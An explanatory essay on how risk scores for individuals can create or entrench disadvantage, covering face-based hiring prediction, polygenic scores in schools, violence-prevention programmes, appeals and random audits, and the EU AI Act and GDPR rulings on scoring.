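Other people's reactions could also explain why faces predict careers. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overestimate attractive people. If managers also prefer faces that look conscientious, people with such faces will earn more, whether or not they are conscientious. A model that predicts pay from faces would then be measuring the managers' prejudice, and its accuracy would not be evidence that it measured anything else. Guenzel and colleagues can adjust for race and attractiveness,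 but not for every way people react to a face.

Using the scores in hiring would combine nearly all the conditions that turn errors into rank. Employers could all run the same software on the same public photograph. Applicants could replace the photograph but not their face, so a bad score might last for decades. Faces also reveal race, sex and age. Applicants might stop investing in themselves. The example above would apply to faces as it does to groups if employers believed that 26% of people with one kind of face were trained and 24% of people with another. Guenzel and colleagues warn that such screening raises concerns about discrimination and personal autonomy.

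### Were the differences there already?

People differed before anyone scored them, and a ranking may just reflect those differences. Intelligence test scores at age 11 predict exam results at 16 far too well for teachers' expectations to explain. Much of the agreement that Bone and colleagues found between language models concerned qualifications that matter for the job. Ten employers may all reject the same person because he can't do the work. Coate and Loury assumed identical groups to show what beliefs alone could do, but people in real groups often grow up with different schools and amounts of money, which would make training harder or more expensive for some than for others.

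People also rank each other without machines. Coate and Loury were writing about human employers, and human recruiters can share a prejudice, for instance against foreign accents. A common model may change how evenly a prejudice spreads among employers. In the experiment with 83,000 invented applications, companies were about 2 percentage points less likely to call back Black applicants, but the gap varied greatly from one company to another. An applicant could escape the worst employers by trying others. He would lose that option if every employer adopted the same biased model, though he wouldn't need it if the model they shared were fair.

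Models can be made fairer, and they sometimes narrow gaps, as universal screening did for gifted classes in one American school district. Two of the models that Bone and colleagues tested were about 7 percentage points less likely to choose Black applicants before post-training, but the difference was close to zero afterwards. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a large company's hiring data that compared several algorithms. One that gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was hard to estimate chose a more diverse group than those that picked the highest estimates. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove in one shared algorithm than in many separate ones.

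When several employers' models reject the same people, the employers could test whether the models are wrong by hiring a small random sample of those people, without telling managers which hires the models had rejected. If these hires did as badly as predicted at several employers, the models would have detected a real difference, but if they did as well as everyone else, the models would have repeated the same mistake.

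This would not settle the question for Coate and Loury's second group, because its members really are less likely to be trained by the time they apply. Researchers would have to change expectations much earlier. They could arrange for employers in randomly chosen towns to promise school-leavers from both groups the same standard and to keep that promise, then count how many from each group trained. If the groups then trained at the same rate, low expectations had been discouraging one of them. If the gap remained even though training paid equally well for both, it would have an earlier cause, perhaps schooling or the cost of the course.

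Researchers could compare machines with people by running a trial in which some employers adopt a common model and others keep their own recruiters. They would follow the applicants for several years and record how many were rejected by every employer they applied to, whether the same people were rejected each year, and which groups they came from. The pymetrics records are the closest existing data, but they show only what the software recommended, not whom the employers hired.

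## What can interrupt the process

A remedy can change what people believe, what institutions do or what the records show. Fixing one may leave the others unchanged. For example, a school that keeps pupils' scores secret can still put the low scorers in an easier class.

### Softening the news

One easy remedy is to explain a score better. Matthews, Zhang and Martschenko (2024), in *Schoolhouse risk*, tested this with low polygenic scores for years of schooling. They ran two studies, each with 1,188 students randomly divided into four groups. One group got a low score alone, one got it with information meant to soften its effect, one got it with information meant to worsen its effect, and the fourth was a control group.

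In the first study, the control group rated their self-esteem, competence, confidence in schoolwork and educational potential higher than students with low scores did. Students who got the softening information rated their competence and confidence higher than those who got the worsening information. The second study found no such difference. Comparing several groups on several questionnaires also makes chance differences more likely, and when the researchers corrected for this, no differences between the low-score groups remained.

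Matthews and colleagues concluded that their studies were too small to show whether the softening information worked. But a study with about 300 students per group would usually detect a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and in the earlier experiments with imagined scores, a low score reduced confidence in schoolwork by 0.62. If the harm was similar here, the studies would probably have detected a benefit if the information removed most of it, but could easily have missed one if it removed only a quarter.

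Another option is to give people a range instead of a label. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2021) calculated the uncertainty in individual polygenic scores for 13 traits, using data on 291,273 people in Britain. Among people whose score put them in the top tenth, fewer than 1% on average had a plausible range that lay entirely within the top tenth. If given their ranges, almost all of them would see that they might not belong there. However, the study didn't test how people react to a range. Officials may also ignore it, as the caseworkers in Douglas County ignored percentages.

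Schools could also withhold scores. *Genetic tests as prophecy* suggests that a low result may do more damage if people in authority, such as teachers, know about it. Schools would lose little by withholding genetic scores. Lin (2026) reports in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* that the best ones explain up to 18% of the differences in cognitive and educational outcomes, but *Can education be personalised using pupils’ genetic data?* found that they added little to what schools already knew about their pupils. Probation officers would lose more without results from SCIL, the Dutch screening test for intellectual disability, because they use them to decide whether to ask shorter and simpler questions.

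### Attaching help to a high score

In the earlier calculation, two identical groups ended up with risks of 40% and 13% because high scores led to punishment in one group and help in the other. Real help may achieve much less. A Chicago programme called READI offered men at high risk of gun violence 18 months of paid work and therapy. An algorithm picked some of the men, and outreach workers or prison and parole staff referred others. Monica Bhatt and colleagues reported in 2024 on a trial in which a lottery decided which of 2,456 men got the offer.

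The offer had no significant effect on the trial's main measure, which combined several kinds of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and killings fell by about 65%, but after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, that drop could have been due to chance. The clearest benefits were among men whom outreach workers had referred. A risk score estimates who is in danger, but those people may not be the ones a programme can help most.

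Help also costs money, and agencies usually buy a score because they don't have enough money to help everyone. Some of what they spend on choosing people more precisely might do more good if they spent it on helping more people. *The genetic lottery goes to school*, a study of Norwegian pupils, found that better schools partly compensated for genetic differences in reading. A school can do this without knowing any pupil's score. The researchers warn that the result may depend on the country and the type of school.

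A score may also fail to bring help to the people who need it. *Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic Scores* argues that if schools separated children by genetic score, the money would more likely go to the schools for high scorers. England's grammar schools and California's special classes give some reason to take this prediction seriously.

### Appeals, expiry dates and limits on reuse

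An appeal can prevent harm if someone with the power to change the decision hears it in time. The Dutch parents accused of benefit fraud could object, but most waited years for redress. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a study of how governments score people for the risk of breaking rules, mentions officials who could not override what they called a clear error. The caseworkers in Douglas County were free to disagree with a score and could correct it immediately.

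Appeals work better against wrong facts than against wrong forecasts. A defendant can prove that he has a job, but the most he can do against a forecast that he'll reoffend is point to something the model left out, since he can't prove that he won't.

Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 45 well-off people and 50 poor people. If 30 of the well-off people and 10 of the poor people appeal, and all of them win, the appeals correct 40 mistakes but leave 15 well-off people and 40 poor people with the wrong label. Having staff review every flag without waiting for an appeal would avoid this, but it would take much more staff time.

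An expiry date limits how long a wrong label can do damage. How much this helps depends on how heavily others rely on the label. Removing old default records, for example, helped Swedes find work but made little difference to Americans. Some labels have a natural expiry date. A two-year forecast of reoffending doesn't cover the fifth year, though a "high" rating may still be in the file. But deleting a label doesn't undo what it has already done. A man who spent three years out of work because of a bad record still has that gap in his CV, and the next employer's software may mark him down for it.

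Limits on reuse would have made a difference in Chicago, where detectives apparently looked for suspects on a list of likely victims. Such limits can also block useful sharing, such as a school's use of benefit records to find children who qualify for free meals. The evidence for appeals and reuse limits comes mostly from cases where they were weak or missing. Those cases show why people might want them, but not how well they would work.

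### Leaving some people alone

An agency that acts on every high score can't see what would have happened if it hadn't. It could find out by treating a random sample of the flagged people as if the model had never flagged them.

In the first worked example, the model seemed to be right about 44% of the people it flagged, but only 30% would have had the outcome without the label. Suppose an agency flags 2,000 such people and takes no action on 400 chosen at random. It should find the outcome in about 44% of the people it acted on and 30% of the others. The difference of 14 percentage points, give or take about 5, is the effect of acting on the label. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal this effect, because a retrained model can settle on predictions that match outcomes its own use helped produce.

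Ignoring warnings at random raises a serious ethical objection. If a child protection office does this, a child may die whom it could have saved, and the family is part of an experiment without having consented. Defenders of the method can reply that an office is already experimenting on everyone if it doesn't know whether its response helps. In the California prison experiment, sending people to a stricter prison seems to have made them more likely to return to prison.

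This reply is convincing when the agency's response is a penalty of doubtful value, but much less so when someone may be in immediate danger. The agency could exclude anyone when it has concrete evidence of danger, exempt people only from penalties and never from help, and stop early if the exempted group does worse. But the more high-risk people it excludes, the less it learns about the people for whom its decisions matter most. A milder method is to hide the score from some officials and let them decide as usual. Northampton County did this in its trial, so a supervisor still considered every child's case.

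Random checks on people whom a model did *not* flag can reveal other mistakes. The US tax agency audits a small random sample of taxpayers. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it didn't consider race. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low earners. In simulations using the random audits, choosing the claimants who had underpaid the most tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to avoid audits that found nothing wrong tended to. The agency could therefore reduce the disparity by changing what its model looked for.

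Amnesty International correctly objects that random samples don't provide a neutral truth, because officials still decide what counts as fraud and how to record it. A random sample can still show whether a model directs checks at the wrong people under a given rule, but not whether the rule is fair.

Ordinary monitoring is cheaper and still useful. OxRec's software errors lasted from 2018 to 2025, and someone could have found them by recalculating a few scores from the published formula. An agency that monitors a tool's effects has to choose its measure carefully. Amnesty International points out that a rise in arrests or detected fraud doesn't mean there is less crime or fraud. It wants governments to specify in advance what a prediction should achieve and how.

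### Why a more accurate model may not help

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually do less harm if officials respond to its labels as they did before. But they may rely on it more because it is more accurate. Suppose an old model wrongly flags 95 people, officials act on a third of its flags, and acting on a wrong flag harms the person one time in five. About six people are harmed. A new model wrongly flags only 48 people, but officials trust it and act on every flag, so about ten people are harmed.

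Accuracy also doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing, as the tax audits show, or if the institution has nothing useful to do with the prediction. Even a large investment in accuracy may change little for an individual. If a polygenic score explained 18% of the variation in schooling instead of 16%, the chance that someone at the upper edge of the bottom tenth of scores would get more schooling than average would fall from about 29% to 27%.

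### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of scoring since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

One ban covers social scoring. Organisations may not use AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. For example, a city could not use such a score to refuse a child a nursery place because of a parent's unpaid parking fines. A lender can still use repayment records to set the price of a loan, because the Act allows lawful assessments for a specific purpose.

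Another ban covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so it wouldn't stop most software of the kind that sent simulated patrols around Oakland. The ban probably wouldn't cover OxRec either, since OxRec scores people who are already suspects or offenders, and an officer makes a separate assessment.

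The Act classes many other systems as high-risk, including some that assess credit, choose job applicants, place pupils or help decide who gets benefits. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval in June to amendments that move the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard for providers' quality management came out only in October 2026.

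In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while people who want more protection from scores object that it does too little for now, since most of those demands won't apply for another year.

The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused an applicant a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. The bureau argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. That argument could have left the applicant with no one to challenge, because the lender couldn't explain a number it hadn't calculated.

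In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The bureau then needs a legal basis for the decision, such as the applicant's explicit consent or a specific law. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must also let the applicant contest the score and ask for a person to review it. Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score may be hard, just as it was hard to tell how far Dutch probation officers relied on OxRec.

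### When people can see why they scored low

In 2025 the same court considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how such a score came about. A company might explain a score by telling them how different data would have changed the result.

This kind of explanation helps a woman whose score is low because of another person's debt, since she can have the mistake corrected. Another woman might learn that her score is low because she changes jobs often. She does, so there is no mistake to correct. She may decide that applying for loans is pointless, or stay in a bad job to improve her score. Either way, she has begun to fit her life to the model, which she could not have done without knowing something about it.

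The risk of discouraging a borrower is a poor reason to hide a score that a lender is using, because most people who get bad news from a genetic test behave much as they did before. Hiding the score also wouldn't protect the borrower from a higher interest rate. Secrecy makes more sense for a score that nobody uses, such as a genetic prediction of a child's schooling, because there is no decision to contest and the score can only encourage or discourage the child. When a decision depends on a score, an institution could tell people the facts and reasons behind it without telling them how they rank against everyone else.

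### Ban or regulate?

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover simple rules as well as AI, and forecasts about places as well as people. It would apply even if a human made the final decision. Amnesty argues that a person becomes a suspect as soon as the system selects them for a check, so even a careful review by an official afterwards is too late to prevent it. For other uses of profiling, Amnesty asks for safeguards such as public registers, independent assessments and effective ways to challenge a decision.

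Advocates of profiling reply that it makes decisions more consistent and directs scarce staff to the cases that matter. Amnesty reviewed 133 academic publications and found little evidence that profiling reduces crime or fraud. Some trials support scoring, but the best of them, from Northampton County, tested a child protection tool, which is not one of the uses Amnesty wants to ban.

Amnesty proposes selecting people for fraud checks at random instead of by profile, which a Dutch state committee on discrimination also recommended in May 2026. Suppose 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and a profile finds fraud in 3% of the claims it selects. To catch 30 fraudsters, an agency would need 1,000 checks with the profile or 3,000 at random. Random selection would put 2,970 innocent people through a check instead of 970, but it would not keep choosing them from the same groups. The extra checks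 may be justified if each takes ten minutes and a mistake does the claimant no harm. An agency whose checks stop a family's income for months should fix that first, whichever method it uses.

Amnesty would also allow investigations based on concrete evidence about an individual. It can be hard to distinguish such evidence from a profile. Amnesty considers it too broad to select everyone with duplicate benefit claims, because few of them will turn out to have committed fraud. But a duplicate claim is a fact about that person's own file and a fairly good reason to look at it.

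A lottery can't replace a forecast in every setting. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to consider what the defendant might do, with or without a score. Banning the score would leave only the judge's own prediction, which may be just as prejudiced and is harder to audit. The case for regulated use is therefore stronger in bail hearings than in fraud checks, provided that courts test whether the score improves judges' decisions.
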